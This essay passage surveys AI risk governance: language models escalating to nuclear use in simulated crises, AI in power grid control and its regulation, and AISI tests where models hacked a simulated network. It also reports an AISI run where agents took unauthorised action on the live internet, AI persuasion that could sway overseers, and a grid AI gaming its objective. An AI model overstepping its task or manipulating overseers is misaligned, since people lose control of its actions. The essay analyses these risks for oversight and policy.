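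A Senate bill would go further by prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The prohibition would apply only to the last step in using a nuclear weapon.

In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but Russia's own phrase "a decisive role" is no more exact.

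States had a chance to agree on a common text at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. One outlet, InDepthNews, reports that Russia alone opposed draft language on AI in nuclear command and control, and that the final draft left it out. The conference then failed to adopt any text, mainly because of a dispute about Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that it was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed text. By then New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired.

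In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". It finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to enforce the human role.

States could do more without waiting for a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stricter approval for riskier uses of AI, including in systems close to nuclear weapons. It also recommends independent reviews, records of what the software did, and tests of how people work with it. The 1979 false alarm suggests that states should also keep at least one route from the sensors to the officers that doesn't pass through the AI.

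### Language models in simulated crises

A language model is more likely to help write a leader's briefing than to control a launch. Several experiments have tested models in simulated crises, but mostly by letting them make the decisions themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

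GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7%, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." This gap suggests that the training greatly reduced nuclear use, although the version without it was also generally erratic. None of the models became significantly less aggressive over the two weeks. Rivera and colleagues called the work an illustrative proof of concept, and developers have since replaced all five models.

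*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer and more realistic game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell.

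By Payne's count, 95% of the games reached the level of "tactical" nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons against military targets. The share with actual nuclear strikes may be a little lower, because the scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above tactical use, so a game could reach that level through threats alone. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning or a wider nuclear campaign, and a simulated accident turned its choice into all-out war.

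Eight of the 30 options open to the models involved a concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior most. In games without a deadline, it rarely escalated to tactical nuclear use and lost all four games against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it escalated to tactical nuclear use in every game and won six of eight. An army that tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it very restrained. But Payne admits that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

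The game's design could explain some of the aggression. The players could win, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Real leaders and their advisers have other things to lose. Payne also notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

Two later studies asked related questions with different designs, so neither replicates Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and put them to eight models as multiple-choice questions. They varied which country the model was advising, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

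The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average across the models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because nuclear states have different strategies and some do threaten early use.

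*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much simpler problem. A country with nuclear weapons faces an opponent that has none and can't retaliate, and the model advises the country on its final move. The instructions call the scenario an academic game and don't mention civilians or morality. Launching guarantees victory. When the country was already winning and didn't need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

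Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. Asked in English, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral concerns that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Five of the nine models showed no such effect and launched in most runs whatever the language.

All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes them easier to compare. The model launched in 93% to 100% of runs in Touchent's game, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games. These rates evidently depend on the rules and wording as much as on the model. Experiments can show that a model is capable of a choice and which circumstances encourage it, but these percentages don't predict how often a model would make that choice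 in a real crisis. A model that recognises the game as a test might also behave differently in a real crisis.

None of the three studies compared the models with people facing the same choices. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that models can be more aggressive than national-security experts.

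The inconsistency is probably the most useful result for anyone deciding whether to let a model advise on nuclear matters. A staff officer short of time would ask once, get a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might have produced the opposite one. Asking several times and showing the leader all the answers would reveal the inconsistency, but would also use up some of the ten minutes.

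### The case for automating retaliation

Some strategists think a little more automation could prevent nuclear war. Deterrence depends on an attacker believing that retaliation will follow, and a surprise strike on the leadership might look attractive if it could stop anyone from ordering retaliation. In 2019 the American defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles were leaving so little time to decide that the United States should consider an automated response system of its own. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats could be more credible because they reduced human control.

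The argument is logically sound, but its importance depends on how likely retaliation already is. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* without retaliation and lose *L* with it, and the probability of retaliation is *r*. Attacking makes sense only if (1 − *r*) × *G* is greater than *r* × *L*, so *r* must be below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If losing one's own cities is 99 times as bad as victory is good, *r* must be under 1%. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all keep nuclear missiles on submarines that are very hard to find, so *r* is already far above that. Raising it from 90% to 99% would add almost nothing to deterrence, while any automatic system would bring some risk of launching by mistake.

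A country with a few missiles and one easily located leader has a stronger reason to automate launch decisions. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would follow a standing order. North Korea is also one of the two nuclear states that have made no promise about human control.

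Automation also deters only enemies who know about it. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, which wasted much of its value as a threat. Publicising such a system would be risky too, because an enemy who knew what set it off could try to trigger or block it.

Hard-to-find submarines are a safer way to make retaliation certain, since a leader who knows the submarines will survive can wait to see whether an alarm is real. AI could weaken this protection without having any role in nuclear command. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The following decade would bring a century's worth of progress, and the navy's newest missile submarines could become detectable long before they were due to retire. Governments might then feel pressure to launch on warning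 or to automate retaliation, and none of the promises about human control restrict the research that would create this pressure.

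## Keeping AI out of power grids, water and other critical infrastructure

Keeping AI out of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure endangers many people, would involve far more organisations than banning it from nuclear launch decisions, which needs the cooperation of nine governments. The United States alone has about 3,000 electric utilities and 50,000 community water systems. Private companies own most of its power system, and local governments run much of its water supply.

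The organisations that run critical infrastructure have everyday reasons to use AI. Unlike a weapon, which can stay in storage, a power grid has to run constantly and match supply to demand from second to second. Better forecasts save fuel and make it easier to rely on wind and solar power, so a utility that rejects AI may charge its customers more for a worse service.

Infrastructure is also heavily automated already. For decades, equipment without any AI has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at nearly every level of operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. Some small controllers run models that spot abnormal readings. At higher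 levels, models look for early signs of equipment faults or predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models mostly run on the business network and work with exported data.

A utility could acquire AI without choosing to, for example when an engineer replaces an old controller, because suppliers increasingly build AI into their equipment. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to demand details of any AI in a product and to keep the ability to disable it.

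### From forecasting demand to operating the grid

A utility might first use AI to forecast a city's electricity demand, so that engineers can schedule power stations a day ahead. If the AI forecasts the usual 2,000 megawatts for a winter evening but an ice storm pushes demand to 2,300, a utility with 200 megawatts on standby will be 100 short. Its generators will slow down under the extra load, and if they slow too much, they will disconnect to avoid damage, blacking out the whole city.

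An engineer who has seen the weather report can override the forecast and order more power in advance. A physical interlock, which makes a particular dangerous action impossible, doesn't help here because the AI isn't taking any action. The independent safety system matters most. Its relays in the substations measure the current's frequency, which falls as the generators slow, and cut power to a few districts to keep the rest supplied. They work whatever the cause of the shortage, but people in those districts still lose their heating.

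Next, the utility lets the AI recommend switching, which means opening and closing circuit breakers to reroute power. After the storm brings down a line, the AI recommends moving 150 megawatts to another line that can safely carry 400. That line is already carrying 300, but its sensor is stuck at 200, so the AI expects the total to be 350 when it will be 450. If the operator approves, the line will overheat, sag into a tree and short-circuit.

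The operator can reject the recommendation, but has no reason to without another source of information. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. Staff also need to notice when the software stops producing alerts. In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed without warning, and for more than an hour the operators didn't realise how serious the problems on their lines were. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software wasn't AI, but operators who had come to rely on an AI adviser could miss a failure in the same way.

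An interlock can keep anyone from sending power into a line while a repair crew is working on it, even if the AI recommends it and the operator approves. An interlock wouldn't stop the overload, but a protective relay would, because it measures the current itself and disconnects the line when the current gets too high. The power then shifts to neighbouring lines, though, which may overload in turn and spread a blackout. A safer arrangement would also have a separate, conventional program calculate the effect of each recommendation before the operator sees it, using different sensors where possible.

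Finally, the utility lets the AI operate the breakers itself. The AI can now respond to a broken line faster than any person, but the stuck sensor directly causes an overload. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The AI could also cause harm when every sensor works. If engineers trained it to minimise the time that lines spend overloaded, it might learn that cutting off a large suburb is the most reliable method. Better data wouldn't fix this misalignment.

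When a manual override ends the AI's control, people have to run the grid themselves. In December 2015, hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within hours because they could send crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. A utility that has relied on AI for ten years might not have enough people who know how to do this. CISA warns about this loss of skills and wants every AI-enabled process to have a way back to older automation or manual operation. This fallback matters because, in Carey and Everitt's terms, an off switch is useful only if switching off is safe.

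Interlocks can still protect repair crews, and a utility could wire a hospital's supply so that no remote command can cut it off. An independent safety system can protect the grid from an AI only if the AI can't change the system's settings. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its network. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed it.

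CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a person in the loop, and thinks large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. AI can still forecast and recommend actions under this advice. Keeping a person in the loop makes more sense for a water treatment plant, where many processes change over hours, than for a grid fault that must be isolated in a fraction of a second. For the grid, the sensible equivalent is to decide beforehand which breakers the AI may operate and how much it may change anything in one step.

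### RAND's simulation of a grid with many AI users

A real grid has many companies whose choices affect one another. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulates what might happen as more of them adopt AI. In the model, generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much consumption to take on. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, but there is a large penalty whenever production and consumption don't match. A single score measures how well the whole system is doing.

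In each round, the program picks one operator at random to reconsider its choice, unless a network fault has cut that operator off. The operator chooses an option with payoff *u* with probability proportional to exp(*T* × *u*), where a higher *T* means a stronger preference for good options. Bad choices are rare but possible. AI-enabled operators can consider every option, while the others consider only options close to their current choice.

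Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds at each level of adoption, from one AI-enabled operator of each kind up to 12. With only a few AI-enabled operators, the score rose and stayed high. With many, it rose faster, but more of the simulations later fell into a much worse equilibrium. Occasional bad choices caused these falls. An operator without AI could make only a small mistake, which the next operator could usually correct, but one with AI could change its output so much that no other operator could make up the difference.

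The collapse did not occur when the AI-enabled operators were also restricted to nearby options. The score then settled at about −970,000, which was better than the bad equilibrium (about −4.5 million) but worse than good runs with few AI users (about −15,000). A somewhat wider range of options might have narrowed the gap with the good runs. Three other possible benefits of AI didn't cause the collapse: faster decisions, more reliable connections, and a stronger tendency to pick the best option.

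This is weak evidence about real grids. "AI" in the model is just a longer list of options, with no forecasting or learning. The model can't represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure, the failures grid engineers fear most. Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the 2020 model they adapted, since their version had a better outcome near zero that the original lacked. They mostly varied one capability at a time, so the results don't settle whether a more accurate AI with every option available would also cause a collapse.

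Still, the mechanism is believable and the remedy is easy to implement. A utility can cap how much an automated system may change in one step, and enforce the cap with equipment the AI can't alter. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or confining AI to less critical parts of the grid.

Precautions like these won't prevent every accident. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Failures in such systems combine in ways nobody foresaw, and there is too little slack to correct them in time. Jackson expects fast, unpredictable AI agents to add to the problem, and argues that a country that adopts AI later but recovers better from accidents could gain more from it overall. For a utility, that is a reason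 to spend money on spare transformers and drills in manual operation, even if the AI has a good record.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules, but they don't apply yet. Its AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Grid equipment often lasts for decades, so a private utility that installs its AI in November 2027 could avoid the rules for a long time.

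The same amendment redefined "safety component", as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or automates work doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

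The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page has examples that closely fit the imaginary utility. It treats software that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown as high-risk, but not software that forecasts demand. Software that warns the control room of a coming outage is also not high-risk, provided that it is just one precaution among several. The Commission reasons that a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. But a missed warning might contribute to one if operators had stopped looking for themselves, as the Ohio case suggests. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance, even when their errors could affect the grid's stability, because the link to any harm is indirect. A court might disagree, given the amended Act's emphasis on what happens when a system fails.

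These examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 and had not finalised by September. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that under the draft a system is high-risk only if its operator is also a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate EU law. The same switching software could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system can still be high-risk when a human is involved, and connected systems that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system. A utility therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having an operator click "approve" or by dividing the work among several AI agents.

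The guidance from CISA and its partners is explicitly voluntary, so a utility that ignores it breaks no law. It offers owners more practical engineering advice than the EU Act does.

Montana has a binding law on AI-controlled infrastructure, but it requires very little. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers from state and local restrictions. One section requires anyone who lets a "critical" AI system control a critical infrastructure facility, even in part, to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The law sets no deadline or penalty, and a plan that meets federal requirements is enough to comply.

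The original bill was much stronger. It required the ability to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. They kept broad exemptions, including one for software that gives recommendations in ordinary language and is subject to a policy against generating unlawful content. A chatbot that advises grid operators on switching might well be exempt.

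| What the AI does | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | CISA guidance (voluntary) | Montana law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand | Not high-risk | Watch for declining accuracy | Probably not covered |
| Recommends switching | High-risk if it supports critical functions such as load distribution | Check its advice against other sensors | Covered if it is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, with exemptions |
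| Operates breakers | Probably high-risk at a designated critical entity | Limit this without a person in the loop, and keep a non-AI fallback | Risk policy required after deployment |

None of these rules bans AI from running a power grid. The EU comes closest to controlling this use by regulating how companies build and supervise the AI system, but the utility still decides which breakers to connect to it.

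### AI as an attacker

A utility that keeps AI out of its control room entirely could still be attacked by hackers who use AI, or by an AI system acting without orders. Excluding AI as an operator restricts only the access that the utility grants, while hardening protects its systems from attackers who were never given access. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of downstream defence.

Some safeguards against AI control also protect against hackers. CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network for AI to analyse elsewhere, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A one-way link can enforce this physically, with only a transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the other. Neither the utility's own AI nor a hacker can then send a command through that link. An AI system that operates breakers from a remote data centre needs an incoming connection,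 which an attacker could also try to use.

Hardening also means fixing flaws in software, and with AI, finding them can be much faster than fixing them. After a tool reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. A utility can try to deal with those first, but it can't always predict which ones they will be.

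A large software company can assign more engineers to fix flaws, but many smaller projects depend on a few volunteers. If AI tools reported 50 real flaws a week to a project that could fix only 10, about 2,000 would remain unfixed after a year, and an attacker with a similar tool could find the same ones.

A published fix also does nothing until someone installs it. A water company may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before it can update a pump controller, and the manufacturer of an old controller may no longer exist. Disconnecting such equipment from the network is often better than waiting for a fix, and it also protects against undiscovered flaws.

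### Why defenders may need AI too

Hardening infrastructure against attack can conflict with keeping AI out of it, because the defender may need AI. If attackers use AI to find flaws and move through a network in minutes, a utility with two security staff can't keep up by reading alerts. It will want AI that watches the network all night, disconnects infected machines and installs fixes. This would give AI much of the power that the utility had tried to withhold, since the same access would let it disconnect the control room or install a bad fix.

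Security software has already caused this kind of damage without AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update did so much harm because security software has deep access to many machines.

Yet the rules are mostly lenient on AI used for security. Montana exempts cybersecurity technology, and the EU's draft guidelines exclude AI that a company uses solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's example is harmless software that monitors a grid's communications network and alerts staff but works independently of the systems that control the grid. An AI security system that can cut off a grid controller, by contrast, might count as a safety component under the amended Act, since its failure could endanger people, but the draft examples don't settle this.

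A utility can reduce the conflict by giving the defending AI different powers in different parts of its systems. It could let the AI isolate an infected office computer immediately, but require a person's approval before the AI disconnects anything in the control network. The AI could search for flaws and test fixes on a copy of the control system, and engineers would install the fixes that work. The AI would have no access to the protective relays. These limits slow the response to an attack somewhat, so the utility also needs to be able to separate the control network from the office network by hand and keep the power on while it deals with the attack.

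That arrangement depends on a staff of engineers, which a small town's water system may not have. An AI defender may be the only kind such a system can afford, so banning AI from its network could leave it more exposed to AI attacks.

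## What an AI could do without being given weapons

The case for access limits assumes that an AI system can cause a catastrophe only through means that people give it. This is true of most software, but doubtful for a system that could obtain the means by itself or get people to act for it. The AI Futures Project argued that locks would eventually fail against a superintelligence, but current models already have some of the relevant abilities, and researchers have begun to measure them.

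### Taking over networked systems

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections and many of the protections a careful company would use. Unlike in AISI's earlier tests, the designers hadn't planted a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research section.

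OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. AISI reported earlier that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an easier simulated network, did so in only three of ten attempts.

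Several conditions of the test favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security fixes.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
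- A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise".

A sceptic can therefore answer that the models broke into a well-secured target that nobody was actively defending. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Results on real products are also less dramatic. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite in tests on real software and hardware.

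The lack of defenders is probably the most important condition, because an attack that lasts 15 hours gives an alert team time to notice it. But many real networks have no such team either. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He also expected freely downloadable models, whose users can remove any safeguards, to reach similar abilities during 2027.

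Some AI systems have already used such abilities without being told to. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that the agents had gone beyond their assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

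AISI had given those agents an internet connection, so a defender of the premise could reply that they still acted through means that people gave them. This reply is fair, but it makes the premise much less useful, because no company has a list of everything a skilled intruder could reach from one connection.

### Why remote control doesn't protect a weapon

The AI Horizon essay pointed out that whoever takes over a remotely flown drone doesn't need its pilot to agree. The drone carries out any command that arrives over its link in the right form, and it cannot independently verify who sent it.

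It is not clear whether an autonomous weapon or a remotely flown drone is safer from hackers. An autonomous weapon may need no communications link after launch, which makes it harder to take over in flight. But it gets its target profile and search area from a computer before launch, and an attacker who altered them could send it against the wrong people. A remotely flown drone is vulnerable for its whole flight, but its crew might notice that it has stopped responding and raise the alarm.

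Human hijackers of remotely flown drones are somewhat limited because they need a pilot for each drone, but an AI system could run many copies of itself as pilots. The drones under its control would in effect be autonomous weapons, even though a law on autonomous weapons would have allowed an army to buy them.

Zero Energy is weak evidence about armed drones, because it imitated a company, whereas armies can encrypt their links and keep flight controls on separate networks. In 2011 the US Air Force found password-stealing software on a support network at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones, but said that the system controlling the aircraft was separate and unaffected. This kind of separation works equally well whether a person or a program chooses the targets, and so does a launcher that someone has to arm by hand.

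### Persuading people

An AI system that can't break into a launcher might persuade someone who has access to it. Two large studies published in 2026 seem to conflict on how worrying this is.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement before and after. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models still shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

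In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

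The other study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

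Both studies found that an open, sustained argument works. They differ on how much influence this gives an AI system, because people outside an experiment can decline to have the argument. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one political firm sent more than 3 million AI-powered text messages during the 2026 American election campaign and got about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

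In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026), the most thorough sceptic, looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and foreign influence campaigns and found almost none. One of his arguments is that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms, yet did worse than the polls predicted. This argument is weaker than his others because those advertisements mostly used AI to make or alter pictures and video, whereas the experiments found the large effects in conversations with AI.

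Elections are also a poor test of whether an AI system could persuade its overseers. A voter can ignore a text message, but an officer supervising an AI system has to read what it writes. The system might need to convince only one or two people, and only long enough to get their approval. Requiring a second officer's approval helps less than it seems to if the same argument works on both.

However, agreeing more strongly with a policy is very different from breaking a rule when doing so could end one's career. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and getting people to give a few pence to charity barely tests that prediction. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests an easy precaution of limiting how much and how fast a system may write to its overseers.

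### Producing dangerous knowledge

An AI system can also contribute to a catastrophe without controlling anything, by telling someone how to cause one. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this is the central danger of artificial superintelligence, and that alignment won't remove it. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) starts from the observation that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern electronics, much of molecular biology, and nuclear weapons. A system that is extremely good at science will therefore be able to find dangerous truths close to the helpful ones.

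An aligned system could refuse to reveal them. But Nielsen doubts that every developer will want such refusals, since armed forces and many open-source groups will disagree with a company that sells chatbots about which knowledge is dangerous. Refusals are also cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. In October 2026 AISI tested another safeguard, removing dangerous material from the data used to train open models of proteins. It worked well, but further training might undo it.

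Nielsen concludes that the hazard remains no matter how well any single system is aligned. He argues that much alignment work makes the hazard worse by speeding up progress towards dangerous capabilities, partly because other developers can reuse the techniques to build less safe models.

Nielsen's argument depends on whether a "recipe for ruin" exists, meaning a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. He acknowledges that nobody knows of one. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards parts of mirror life jointly published a warning and gave up the work. The episode suggests that such recipes may be possible and that people sometimes stop in time.

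The argument also depends on somebody wanting to use the recipe. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members, including trained scientists, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Its attacks killed people and affected thousands, but all fell far short of what its leaders wanted. A sceptic could conclude that carrying out such a plan is harder than knowing how to do it, but Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would also supply the missing competence.

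The best reply, in Nielsen's view, is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment, suppliers can screen what customers order, and the police can watch dangerous groups, all with help from AI. Nielsen agrees that this will work in the short term, as it has for thousands of earlier inventions, but he objects that it assumes capabilities will grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Experts can badly misjudge how fast capabilities will grow. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

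These defences are also access limits, but they apply to people and materials rather than AI systems. They work best when the weapon needs something scarce. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed that a very simple bomb was possible, yet nobody is known to have built one at home, perhaps because nuclear material is so hard to get. Governments would have much less to restrict if a weapon could be made from common ingredients.

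Nielsen may be too quick to dismiss what alignment can do here. If the most capable models refuse dangerous requests, and freely available ones take several months to catch up, governments get a short but useful period to prepare.

### Gaining influence as institutions come to rely on AI

All of this could happen gradually and without going against anyone's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future by handing over one useful task after another.

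Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people, even imperfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason, which they think matters as much, is that institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A company has to attract workers and customers, and a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

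If AI systems do the work more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Wages shrink as a share of income, so people's spending has less influence on what companies produce. A government funded by taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' consent less. The earlier argument about coups was that a ruler with automated soldiers no longer depends on human ones, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of society. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, so restraint by one company achieves little.

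Each AI system in this scenario could do exactly what its owner asks, without seizing anything, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't help much either, because influence passes to AI through ordinary decisions about hiring, investment and public services.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might struggle to stop this process because the pressures reinforce one another. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Fast economic growth might also hide the problem.

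This answer isn't conclusive. Some governments already rely largely on income that needs little labour, such as oil money. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one, so strong institutions may be able to keep serving people they no longer need for work. Workers have also adapted to every previous wave of machines, as labour's stable share of income shows. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually take those too, and past experience can't settle whether it will.

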